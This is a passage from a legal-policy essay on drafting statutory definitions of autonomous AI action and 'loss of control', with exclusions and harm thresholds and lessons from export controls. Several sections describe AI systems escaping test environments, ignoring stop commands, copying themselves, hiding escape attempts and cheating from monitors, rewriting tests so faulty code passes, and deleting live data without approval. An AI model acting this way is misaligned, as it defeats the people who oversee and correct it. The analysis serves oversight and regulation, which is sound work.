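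The exclusion for routing follows the same logic, distinguishing programs that run without human help by what they decide. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 50,000 shares. A program that only chooses whether to send the order to Paris or Frankfurt falls outside the definition. If the program splits the order into 200 smaller ones and decides when to send each, it is engaged in algorithmic trading.

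That would be a sound principle for AI statutes generally. A definition that measured only human involvement would treat both programs the same. MiFID II can define algorithmic trading broadly partly because the definition does not require misconduct, which other rules cover, including those on spoofing. Firms that engage in algorithmic trading must notify their regulator and maintain controls against faulty orders.

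### General-purpose agents

| Field | Decision or task | Human role that matters |
|---|---|---|
| UK vehicles | Controlling the vehicle's motion | Monitoring in order to intervene immediately |
| US weapons | Selecting and engaging a target | Choosing the target; the power to override does not count |
| EU trading | Determining details of an order | Making the decision at each stage |

Each of these definitions covers a single function, so the drafter knew which act to describe, roughly how quickly it happens, what a mistake could cause and who would normally be in charge. The people applying the law can examine records of one kind of event. Driving systems cannot trade shares, so nobody had to write a definition of autonomy that covered both driving and trading.

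A general-purpose agent may book a flight, rewrite a database and negotiate with another company's agent within an hour. A drafter cannot list every task in advance, and the same operation can be trivial or serious depending on its content. Sending an email, for example, could mean confirming lunch or giving a supplier's bank details to a thief. The human's role also varies more than a driver's, because one user may read every step while another approves everything at the start. Broad phrases such as SB 53's are attractive for these reasons, but they leave the hard questions to whoever applies them.

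The alternative is to build a definition for agents from several functions. IMDA moves toward this by recommending human approval for irreversible and high-stakes actions, while accepting that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential. A statutory list would help, since developers could program the agent to stop and ask before taking a listed action. But the list would omit any actions its drafters did not foresee.

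### A sample clause

A definition along these lines could read:

*An AI system takes an autonomous action if it selects and carries out a consequential act that no authorized person either approved specifically or was monitoring with the ability to stop it in time.*

- *A system selects an act if the system, and not a person or a rule that a person wrote, determines what the act is, what it affects or when it takes place.*
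- *A consequential act is one that, outside a test environment, transfers money or property, deletes data, changes access to a computer system or installs software, and that the person responsible cannot undo without loss or another party's consent.*
- *A person approves an act specifically only if the person knows what it will do and has the authority and time to refuse it. For a purchase, it is enough to approve the kind of item and a total price.*

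The clause follows the weapons and trading rules in focusing on particular decisions, and the UK Act in how it treats monitoring. It does not cover the spam filter, because a user can move a message back to the inbox.

Every night, a backup script copies a company's files and deletes copies more than 30 days old. Nobody approves the deletions, and nobody could restore the deleted copies. But a person wrote the rule that determines which copies the script deletes and when, so the script does not select the act and falls outside the clause. If the company replaces the rule with an AI system that judges which old copies are worth keeping, the system's deletions are autonomous actions unless someone checks the list of deletions first.

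A developer asks a coding agent to fix a slow website. The agent edits the code in a copy that keeps every earlier version, so the developer can undo the edits and the clause does not apply. The agent then decides to delete a table of customer records from the live database, which has no backup. If it first shows the developer the table's name and the number of records, and she agrees, she has specifically approved the deletion. If she only chose "allow all actions" at the start of the session and is away when the agent deletes the table, the deletion is an autonomous action. The deletion is also autonomous if she approves it on a screen that reads only "Run database update?", because she doesn't know what the update will do.

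**An agent that makes purchases.** A customer tells an agent to buy ink for his printer for no more than $40. The agent chooses a shop and a product and spends $35. This purchase is not an autonomous action, because the customer approved the kind of item and the limit on the total price. If the ink is no longer available and the agent buys a $200 printer instead, that purchase is an autonomous action. Every purchase under an open-ended instruction to "keep the office stocked" is also an autonomous action. The clause refers to a total price because an agent with a limit of $40 per order could otherwise place a thousand orders.

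| System | Outside the clause | Inside the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Backup script | Deletes copies under a fixed 30-day rule | An AI replacement chooses which copies to delete |
| Coding agent | Deletes a table after the developer sees the details and agrees | Deletes it under a general permission |
| Purchasing agent | Buys the requested item within the total price | Buys something else, or has no total price |

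The clause's list omits persuasion, publication and physical movement, so it would not cover an agent that posted a private medical file online unless the drafter added disclosure of data. "Authorized" also needs a definition. Without one, a thief who stole an employee's account could approve the agent's actions, and the clause would no longer cover them. "A rule that a person wrote" is harder to apply when the rule depends on a model's judgment, such as an instruction to delete any file that the model rates as unimportant. The model should count as selecting the file in that case, because it decides what the deletion affects.

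The actions covered by the clause are not necessarily wrongful, and many users will want agents that work this way. A coding agent with general permission could take dozens of autonomous actions in an afternoon. The definition alone therefore suits a light duty, such as keeping a record of each action and any approval. A duty to report to the government would need a further condition, such as serious harm or a violation of the agent's instructions.

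## Defining loss of control

Loss of control generally means that the people responsible for a system can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop it. A coding agent with general permission to delete files can act autonomously all afternoon without loss of control, as long as its operator can still narrow its access or stop it. Most statutes that use the phrase don't define it. SB 53 lists "loss of control of a frontier model" among its critical safety incidents without defining it. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines 22 terms, including "property" and "deploy", but not loss of control. The section-by-section summary that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published with the bill repeats the phrase without explaining it.

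### Four readings of the phrase

A court or a compliance officer could plausibly read "loss of control" in at least four ways.

| Reading | An event that meets it | Why the event fails the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| Any act outside the model's permission | In a sealed test environment, an engineer tells an agent to edit one file, and it edits a second as well | The agent never left the test environment |
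| Leaving the test environment | An agent under test finds an open connection and reaches the public internet, then halts at the first stop command | The stop command worked |
| Failure of a stop command | An agent keeps working through two stop commands, until an engineer switches off its server four minutes later | The engineer regained control |
| Lasting inability to direct the system | A model copies itself to rented computers that its developer cannot find | |

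The readings are mostly ordered from broad to narrow, but a narrower reading can cover cases that a broader one does not, since a stop command can also fail inside a test environment.

The everyday meaning of "loss of control" fits the middle of the table. The loss can be temporary, since a driver who skids on ice and recovers two seconds later has still lost control of the car. Researchers often mean something more serious. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts wrote for some thirty governments, describes loss-of-control scenarios as ones with no clear path to regaining control. A regulator would rely on the everyday meaning against a developer who cited the researchers' definition to avoid a penalty.

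The FRONTIER Act also uses a second phrase, defining catastrophic risk to include a model "evading control" of its developer or user. Courts usually presume that different phrases in a statute have different meanings, and these two could differ. If staff accidentally lock themselves out of the computer running a model, they have lost control of the model, but it has not evaded their control. A drafter who wants to cover only the model's own conduct should use "evading control" in both places.

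### How much harm each text demands

The vagueness matters less in SB 53, because the category covers only loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The injury need not be serious. If a frontier model that directs warehouse robots ignores its operators and a robot breaks a worker's finger, the developer must report the incident. If the model instead destroys $900 million of inventory and hurts nobody, the developer has no incident to report in this category, and the loss is below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

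Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control need not cause harm to be reportable, so the words "loss of control" alone determine what the developer must report. How they are read could change the number of reports enormously. In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and exceed their permission in one task out of 100,000. One in 100 of those cases involves leaving a test environment, and a stop command fails in one in 100 of the escapes. The developer would file 3,650 reports a year if loss of control means exceeding permission, about 37 a year if it means leaving a test environment, and roughly one every three years if it means that a stop command fails.

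Neither end of that range is useful to a regulator. If companies had to report every stray file edit, the regulator would receive thousands of reports and struggle to find the important ones. A duty to report only lasting loss of control would give the regulator almost no warning, and by then the company could no longer comply with an emergency order to suspend the model.

### Escapes from test environments

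Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred, so it cannot wait for a full investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a report that is ten days late could cost $10 million. Unless regulations add to the list, the report need only contain the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

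Some supporters of the bill argue that it already makes every escape from a test environment reportable within 72 hours. They reason that a sealed environment is one of the developer's controls, so a model that gets out has defeated a control, whether or not anyone is hurt. A remark by Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, fits this reading. In the July announcement from Rep. Trahan's office, she described a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

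That is weak evidence of what the text means, because courts give little weight to a single legislator's remarks. A developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it stopped within a minute. Supporters have therefore asked the sponsors to write the test-environment reading into the definition.

Leaving the definition to the agency would be risky. The bill requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules on safety frameworks, licensing and model modifications, but does not expressly authorize the Under Secretary to define loss of control. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts decide what an ambiguous statute means without deferring to the agency's interpretation. The first authoritative definition might therefore come from a court in a penalty case, years after the law took effect.

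The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about a different proposal, which would have left a federal center to develop the missing measurements later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute notes that loss of control has no agreed evaluation method. It compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

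The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The article notes that an agent's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The two bills, introduced in Congress on the same day, could therefore treat the same escape in opposite ways.

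### The risk of rewarding concealment

A test environment with any network connection is very hard to seal, so a developer that wants to file fewer reports cannot rely on patching holes. It may also train its models not to attempt an escape. But it can penalize only the attempts it detects, so a model may learn to try only when nobody is likely to notice, much as the model in Baker's experiment learned to keep its cheating out of its written reasoning. A regulator who saw the number of reports fall could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at hiding their attempts. The separate trigger for deceiving the developer would cover some of the hidden attempts, but only if someone detected them.

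A developer has reasons to avoid finding out about an escape. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns of the escape, not when it should have learned of it, so poor activity logs can postpone the deadline indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act's fines do not explain this incentive, because they apply to failing to report an escape, not to the escape itself. A developer may worry more about lawsuits, state attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports, or an emergency order.

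Aviation regulators faced a comparable problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if it involved no crime or accident and the pilot reports it to a confidential program within ten days. A drafter could offer developers similar protection by barring the government from basing a penalty on a prompt report. The statute would also need to require logs good enough to reveal an escape, since a company can't report one it hasn't detected. The FRONTIER Act usefully lets members of the public file reports too, so if an escaped model entered a business's computers, the business could report it without waiting for the developer.

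### The November 2026 revision of the FRONTIER Act

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of the bill. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico account that the rewritten bill would expand incident reporting. Neither that account nor the trade press coverage mentions a definition of loss of control.

The better-documented change concerns state reporting laws. The July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The November summary replaces this with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that this would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Trahan had not released the full text by November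 29.

A federal floor, which overrides weaker state rules, makes the lack of a definition for "loss of control" a bigger problem. Suppose a state gives developers seven days to report that a frontier model has left its test environment. If the federal phrase covers such escapes, the state's deadline is the weaker rule and gives way. If the phrase covers only lasting loss of control, the state law reaches more events and arguably survives. Developers could not tell which reporting rule to follow until a court had interpreted the phrase.

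On the same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would also require incident reports and let states go further. In the announcement, Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments", but it does not define loss of control. The Act's sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the wording, so they could still add a definition with little political difficulty.

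### Existing attempts at a definition

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, describes loss of control as risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. This is a good description of what developers should study before releasing a model, which is its purpose. It would work badly as a trigger for incident reports, because a reporting deadline needs an event with a date. If a model ignores one instruction in a thousand, humans arguably can't direct it *reliably*, but nobody could name the day they lost that ability.

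S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill that also uses the term "scheming behavior", defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by listing kinds of conduct. Some items are specific, such as altering safety constraints without authorization or subverting a shutdown mechanism. Another covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which includes an assistant that books a meeting for Wednesday when its user asked for Tuesday. Whether the item covers every bug depends on whether a court emphasizes instructions or programming, because faulty conventional software follows its programming but departs from its operator's instructions.

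The bill limits the damage from this broad definition in two ways. It applies only to advanced systems above a computing threshold, and it uses the definition mainly to tell government evaluators what to look for, so a misbooked meeting does not trigger a reporting deadline. But the definition is still too broad for the evaluation to be useful. Testers who must estimate how likely a model is to act contrary to an instruction will find that every model is almost certain to do so, and their estimates will not help anyone compare models.

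The EU AI Act's own reporting trigger avoids the idea of control altogether. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

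The providers of the most capable models must report such incidents without undue delay. The definition is easier to apply than "loss of control" because hospitals, utilities and insurers already record most of these harms. But it is too narrow for frontier models, since a model that escapes its test environment and reads another company's files, leaving them intact, may have caused none of the four results. The word "indirectly" could also make the definition cover harms only remotely connected to the system.

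The code of practice partly fills the gap. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it expressly includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. Engineers can recognize and date such an event. But the rule doesn't cover an escape in which the agent enters a system it was supposed to stay out of while its weights stay in place, unless the intrusion amounts to a serious breach.

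### Van Buren and unauthorized access

Computer-misuse law has dealt with the same ambiguity for decades. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorization or "exceeds authorized access". Unlike the AI texts, the Act defines its own phrase, as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

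Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to search a license-plate database for police work. An acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's plate, and he did. The acquaintance was cooperating with the FBI. Prosecutors argued that Van Buren had exceeded his access because department policy barred personal searches, and a jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Justice Barrett wrote in the Court's opinion that the definition covers people who enter off-limits parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to access. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" question. Van Buren's password gave him access to the database, so his motive for opening it made no difference under this statute.

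The Court relied mainly on the statute's wording, particularly the word "so", but it also considered the consequences of the government's reading. Many employers allow staff to use work computers only for business, so under that reading an employee who sent a personal email or read the news on one would commit a federal crime. The Court warned that the statute would then cover "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

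Justice Thomas objected in dissent that permission is normally given for a particular purpose. He wrote that a valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. His objection is strong, since most people would say that Van Buren had no right to do what he did. The majority's answer works because other rules, including bribery laws and the department's own discipline, can punish the misuse, while a computer crime that depended on every employer's policies would leave people unsure what was illegal.

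Defining loss of control as "any act outside permission" would apply to AI the same reading the Court rejected. Instructions to an agent are even more numerous than workplace policies, and agents break them in trivial ways every day. A reporting duty doesn't need to be as narrow as a crime, because nobody goes to prison over a mistaken report. But when the duty carries a 72-hour deadline and daily penalties of $1 million, companies need to be able to tell in advance which events they must report.

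### A test based on access boundaries

The gates approach suggests asking where the model went and whether it stopped when told, instead of whether it did as its users wished. A definition could read:

*Loss of control of a frontier model means an event in which the model, directly or through another system,*

- *gains access to a computer system, account, credential or data that a technical barrier, or a written access rule made before the event by the model's developer or operator, had closed to it; or*
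- *continues to use software tools for more than one minute after an authorized person orders it to stop.*

This wording leaves out the stray file edit in the first table, because the agent had access to both files and only broke an instruction about its task. It covers the ignored stop commands. If the test's rules prohibited outside connections, it also covers the brief internet connection and the copy on rented computers.

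| What the agent does | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Books the wrong flight with the account it was given | Outside: the account was open to it |
| Sends a customer list to a competitor, using files and an email account it is allowed to use | Outside: a serious misuse, but no closed boundary |
| Finds an administrator's password in a file it may read, then uses it to open payroll records | Inside: the password and the records were closed to it |
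| Tries a blocked network address and gets an error | Outside: the barrier held |
| Starts a second agent with wider access and has it fetch the payroll records | Inside: it gained access through another system |
| Goes on sending permitted emails for ten minutes after a stop command | Inside: the command failed |

The customer list is this test's equivalent of Van Buren's search. If nobody approved the email, a rule on autonomous actions could cover it, provided the drafter had listed disclosure of data as a consequential act. Broadening "loss of control" to include the email would again make every disobeyed instruction count as a loss of control.

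*Van Buren* left open whether a gate must be technical or may also exist only in a contract or policy. For AI, written rules must count, because many escapes happen when someone forgets to close a connection, and a purely technical test would treat the open connection as permission. But counting written rules could bring back the problem the Court avoided if a company's rules prohibited "inaccurate work" or "unhelpful conduct". The clause therefore counts only rules about access. The rule must also predate the event, so that neither the company nor the regulator can change the boundary afterwards.

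Companies could respond by leaving their agents' access unrestricted. An agent with every password and no access rules can never cross a boundary, so its developer would never have an escape to report. The second part of the clause limits this loophole because it applies regardless of the agent's permissions. The clause would still reward the least careful company unless a safety framework required developers to set boundaries for each test and each internal deployment.

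The one-minute limit is arbitrary, like most numerical limits. An agent may need a few seconds to finish a database entry safely, but a much longer limit would let a fast agent send thousands of messages before it had to stop. A dropped network connection that keeps the stop command from arriving will sometimes count as loss of control. This error is tolerable because a developer should fix any fault that prevents its stop command from reaching a frontier model.

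Computer-misuse laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protect the computer's owner, whereas a definition of loss of control should protect the authority of whoever is responsible for the model. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and it obeys, the hospital is the victim of unauthorized access, but the agent has remained under its user's control. The event should be classified as a cyberattack rather than a loss of control, unless the agent also crossed a boundary that its developer had set.

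The clause would still cover small events, such as an agent in a company laboratory that opens a neighboring test folder it was barred from and stops at once. Three days is a short time to report that. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and a drafter could move contained incidents like this into that summary. The 72-hour report would then apply when the model reached a system outside the company or ignored a stop command. If the developer could no longer find or stop the model, it should call the government immediately, because it would need help.

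## Writing exclusions and harm thresholds

An agent that opens the wrong test folder and stops at once can meet a reasonable definition of loss of control, but few regulators would want an urgent report about it. A drafter can narrow the reporting duty in two ways. An exclusion removes a named kind of case from the definition. A harm threshold leaves the definition unchanged but applies the duty only above a certain level of damage or risk of damage.

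Developers can often tell before acting whether an exclusion will protect them, but an exclusion also covers dangerous events that fit its description. A threshold based on actual harm avoids that problem, but it is met only after people have suffered, so it is poorly suited to a duty to give early warning. A threshold based on risk applies earlier but is less certain, because the likelihood of deaths is harder to establish than their number. SB 53 uses all three devices.

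### SB 53's three exclusions

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from its definition of catastrophic risk, which affects every provision that relies on that definition, including the rules on safety frameworks and the deception trigger. The exclusions do not affect the incident categories for loss of control and for stolen or altered model weights, which do not mention catastrophic risk.

In AGORA's copy of the statute, the first exclusion covers a model's output if the public can get the same information "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, not counting other foundation models. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to the danger the textbook already poses. Without this exclusion, a developer might have to block material that is available in libraries.

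A developer could abuse the exclusion by pointing to forty published papers that together contain every step in making a pathogen. A model that selects and orders the relevant steps and explains why a user's attempt failed has supplied something that none of the papers contains. The word "form" suggests that a court should compare the finished instructions, not the separate facts, with public sources, but the statute could state this directly. The statute also doesn't specify when the information must have been public. If a user posts the model's answer on a forum, the developer might argue that the forum is now a public source. A drafter could require that the information was public before the model produced it. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help the developer of an agent that used a published technique to carry out an attack.

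**Lawful activity of the federal government.** States have little power to regulate federal agencies' operations, and this exclusion keeps SB 53 from covering, for example, the military's use of a model to plan a cyber operation. The text does not mention contractors, so a developer running a model for the Department of Defense might claim that the whole project is federal activity. California officials could not easily check that claim if the contract were classified. The exclusion should not apply if the model departs from its instructions during a lawful federal project, because the risk then comes from the model's conduct. Limiting the exclusion to acts that a federal agency directs would make this clear.

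The last exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. If a hospital uses a model to draft letters while a separate program miscalculates drug doses, the model's developer should not be held responsible for the doses. But the definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion seems redundant.

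Redundant words can still cause trouble, because courts try to give every clause some effect. A developer might argue that the legislature meant to set a higher threshold whenever other software is involved, and agents nearly always use other software. In an attack on a bank, a model might find the flaw, an ordinary scanning program might map the network, and a third program might copy the accounts. The developer could claim that the other two programs carried out most of the attack. Deleting the exclusion would remove that argument without exposing the developer to liability in the hospital case.

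### How much harm each text requires

Representative Ted Lieu's office published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated July 13, ten days before he introduced the bill. It lists four kinds of "covered incident", all of which must happen outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages
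- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million apply only to the second kind of incident. The other three require no harm, and any of the four allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an emergency order. The draft therefore does not limit shutdown orders to systems that have caused a catastrophe. A model that hid one harmless action from a monitor would be enough for an emergency order, but the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a full shutdown in that case. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order.

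The draft defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, "including" four kinds of conduct. Two of these are disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context" and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights. Because the four kinds are only examples, the definition could also cover a coding agent that rewrites a test so its faulty program passes. Replacing "including" with "by doing any of the following" would limit the definition to the listed conduct.

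| | SB 53's catastrophic risk | Kill Switch Act's second kind of incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | At least 10 deaths |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | At least $100 million in economic damages |
| Grouping of losses | "A single incident" | Not specified |
| What the figures measure | A foreseeable risk | Harm that has already happened |
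| Kind of conduct | Weapons assistance, listed crimes and cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or evading control | Any unintended conduct |

The Kill Switch Act's lower figures do not make it broader in every case. If an agent's attack on a chemical plant kills 9 people and seriously injures 400, it far exceeds SB 53's threshold for deaths and serious injuries. It meets the Kill Switch Act's threshold only if economic damages reach $100 million, because the Act doesn't count injuries. An agent that grounds several airlines for a week might cost them $1.5 billion in ticket sales without damaging anything. That loss would meet the Kill Switch Act's threshold for economic damages, but SB 53's monetary threshold covers only property, and future sales may not be "property" even though SB 53 defines the term to include intangible things.

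### Two hundred linked losses

The words "single incident" can matter more than the figures. For example, a frontier model running as an agent could find a flaw in a widely used accounting program and, over 20 days, steal $10 million from each of 200 companies, ten a day, for a total of $2 billion.

| | SB 53: more than $1 billion | Kill Switch Act: at least $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each theft is separate | Never met; each loss is 1 percent of the threshold | Never met; each loss is 10 percent of the threshold |
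| The thefts count together | Met on day 11, with the 101st theft | Met on day 1, with the tenth theft |

SB 53 does not define "incident". The shared model, flaw and goal favor counting one incident, while the separate victims, dates and transfers favor counting 200. Insurers have disputed the same question. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed twice on policies that paid up to about $3.5 billion per "occurrence", because two planes had hit two towers. Some insurers owed for one occurrence and others for two, depending on each policy's wording.

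The Kill Switch Act has no "single incident" wording, and "conduct" can naturally describe a series of acts, so the thefts would probably count together. However, the bill's phrase "unintended by a developer or operator" could mean that only one of them must lack intent or that both must. If a criminal operator ordered the thefts, the operator intended them but the developer did not, so they would meet this requirement only under the first reading.

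The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains a better model for adding up losses. One of its thresholds counts losses to one or more people over a year, and in cases that the federal government brings, it also counts losses from "a related course of conduct" affecting other computers. An AI statute could provide: *Losses arise from a single incident if the same model, or copies of it, caused them within 12 months through the same flaw, instruction or goal.*

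A clause like this can also combine too many small losses. If a model repeats one mistake about tax deductions to 10 million people and each loses $150, the total loss is $1.5 billion. SB 53 would still exclude the mistake, because bad tax advice is not on its list of covered conduct. The Kill Switch Act has no such list, so the same mistake could qualify as an incident.

Even with the clause, SB 53's threshold would give little early warning. The thefts would pass $1 billion on day 11, after half the money was gone, and a developer that took the full 15 days could report on day 26, almost a week after the thefts ended. A reporting duty needs either a much lower figure or a trigger based on conduct, such as the first unauthorized transfer.

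### The control on intrusion software

Exclusions raise harder questions when a definition mistakenly covers researchers working on the danger it addresses. In 2013, for example, governments wrote a broad definition of hacking tools for export controls, then spent years adding exclusions to it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that agree on a list of weapons and dual-use technologies (those with civilian and military uses) to control. Each member applies the list through its own law. Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France then persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to the list.

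To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would follow outside instructions. The notes excluded several products by name, including debuggers, which programmers use to find errors, and software for tracking lost equipment.

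The control applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself. This was meant to let researchers exchange samples of malicious code while controlling the kits that companies sold to police forces and intelligence agencies.

The US Department of Commerce proposed its version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required a license to export covered items to any country except Canada. The control would have covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. A firm in Texas would have needed a license to send such a product to its own office in London, although officials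 would have reviewed the application favorably.

### The researchers' objections

Security researchers Bratus, Capelis and colleagues had already argued, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...* (2014), that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its possible uses. Microsoft's Detours library changes the execution path of programs so that engineers can monitor and repair them, and BlackICE, an early Windows firewall, installed itself in the same way. Researchers also build tools that generate attacks automatically, which helps them decide which flaws to fix first. Bratus and colleagues predicted that a short list of exempt products would never be enough, because security software combines so many techniques.

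The Detours example is weaker than it looks because the definition also required the software to be designed to avoid detection or defeat protection. But Bratus (2015) argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that this condition excluded little of practical value, since attack techniques that cannot get past current protections are obsolete and researchers do not study them. Defenders also have to defeat protective measures, because malware such as ransomware uses them to resist removal.

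Bratus's main argument was that a program's code does not reveal its "standard" path. The standard path is whatever the programmers meant the program to do, so a definition that was supposed to avoid questions of intent depended on the intent of the people who wrote the attacked software. Even a security patch changes the path. The Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, because an investigator must establish which goals the developer or operator intended before identifying an unintended one.

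Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning roughly software that, without informed permission, sends out data it did not create. This definition describes the surveillance that governments wanted to prevent, but it might still have covered too much, because permission counted only if an interface clearly showed the scope of the access and everyone who would receive the data. They expected ordinary phone apps to meet this requirement, but many apps disclose less.

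Some objectors did not oppose all controls. In joint comments, the digital rights group EFF (2015) described the human rights abuses that surveillance exports made possible, but still warned that the proposal would harm research and testing tools.

### The 2017 exclusions and the 2021 rule

The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments and dropped the proposal. The United States failed to get narrower wording at Wassenaar in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which contains the eventual US rule, describes three changes:

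- The control now covers products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of products that operate or communicate with it.
- It excludes software limited to basic updates that the system's owner or administrator has authorized.
- It excludes technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analyzing it with them, in order to fix it. Incident response means giving such people the information they need about a particular incident. Both exclusions describe an activity and a recipient rather than products, so new tools don't make them outdated. A researcher who explains a flaw to the company that can repair it is clearly protected, but one who sends the same explanation to a student abroad may not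 be, because the student isn't responsible for fixing it. Hinck noted that the changes kept the broad definition of intrusion software, which could still affect legitimate tools used for other purposes.

The 2021 rule dealt with many of those tools through a license exception for cybersecurity exports. The exception works like this for a US company exporting a controlled testing tool:

| Recipient | Does the company need a license? |
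|---|---|
| A private software firm in France | No |
| A private bank in a country that the US lists as a national security concern | No, because banks receive favorable treatment |
| A retailer in the same country | Yes, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| The interior ministry of the same country | Generally yes |

The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has "reason to know", that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's authorization. Because "reason to know" is an objective standard, an exporter cannot rely on the exception while ignoring obvious signs of misuse. A separate note lets the government ask for information to check that claims under the disclosure and response exclusions are genuine.

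The resulting rule is workable but complicated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) answers 34 questions about it, explaining for instance that it does not cover published software. The agency estimated that companies would file 170 more license applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. That figure covers about half an hour of paperwork per application but leaves out the cost of finding out whether a license is necessary, which is probably much larger. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022), more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision.

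### "Specially designed" parts and medical software

US export rules also show how to organize a long set of exclusions. Many of their entries, including the one on intrusion software, cover items "specially designed" for some purpose. Since 2013, the rules have defined that phrase in two steps. The first covers any item with properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any part or software for use with a controlled item. The second excludes parts and software that meet any of several listed conditions.

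A screw for a military aircraft meets the first step, but a release for ordinary fasteners excludes it. Another release covers a part equivalent to one used in an uncontrolled product that is in production. A third covers parts developed for general use, but the company must prove this with documents from the time of development. This documentation requirement is useful for AI law because it prevents a company from inventing an innocent purpose after an investigation begins.

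Congress took a similar approach to medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The legal definition of a medical device is broad enough to cover a great deal of hospital software, so the Act removed five groups of software functions:

- administrative tasks, such as billing and scheduling
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, without any link to treating disease
- keeping electronic patient records, under certain conditions
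- storing, transferring or displaying medical data
- some support for clinical decisions

The last exclusion, the most relevant to AI, covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for them and does not have to rely mainly on the software. It does not cover software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly. A program that suggests a drug and shows a doctor the relevant guidelines can therefore fall outside the definition of a device, while one that looks for tumors in a scan is still a device.

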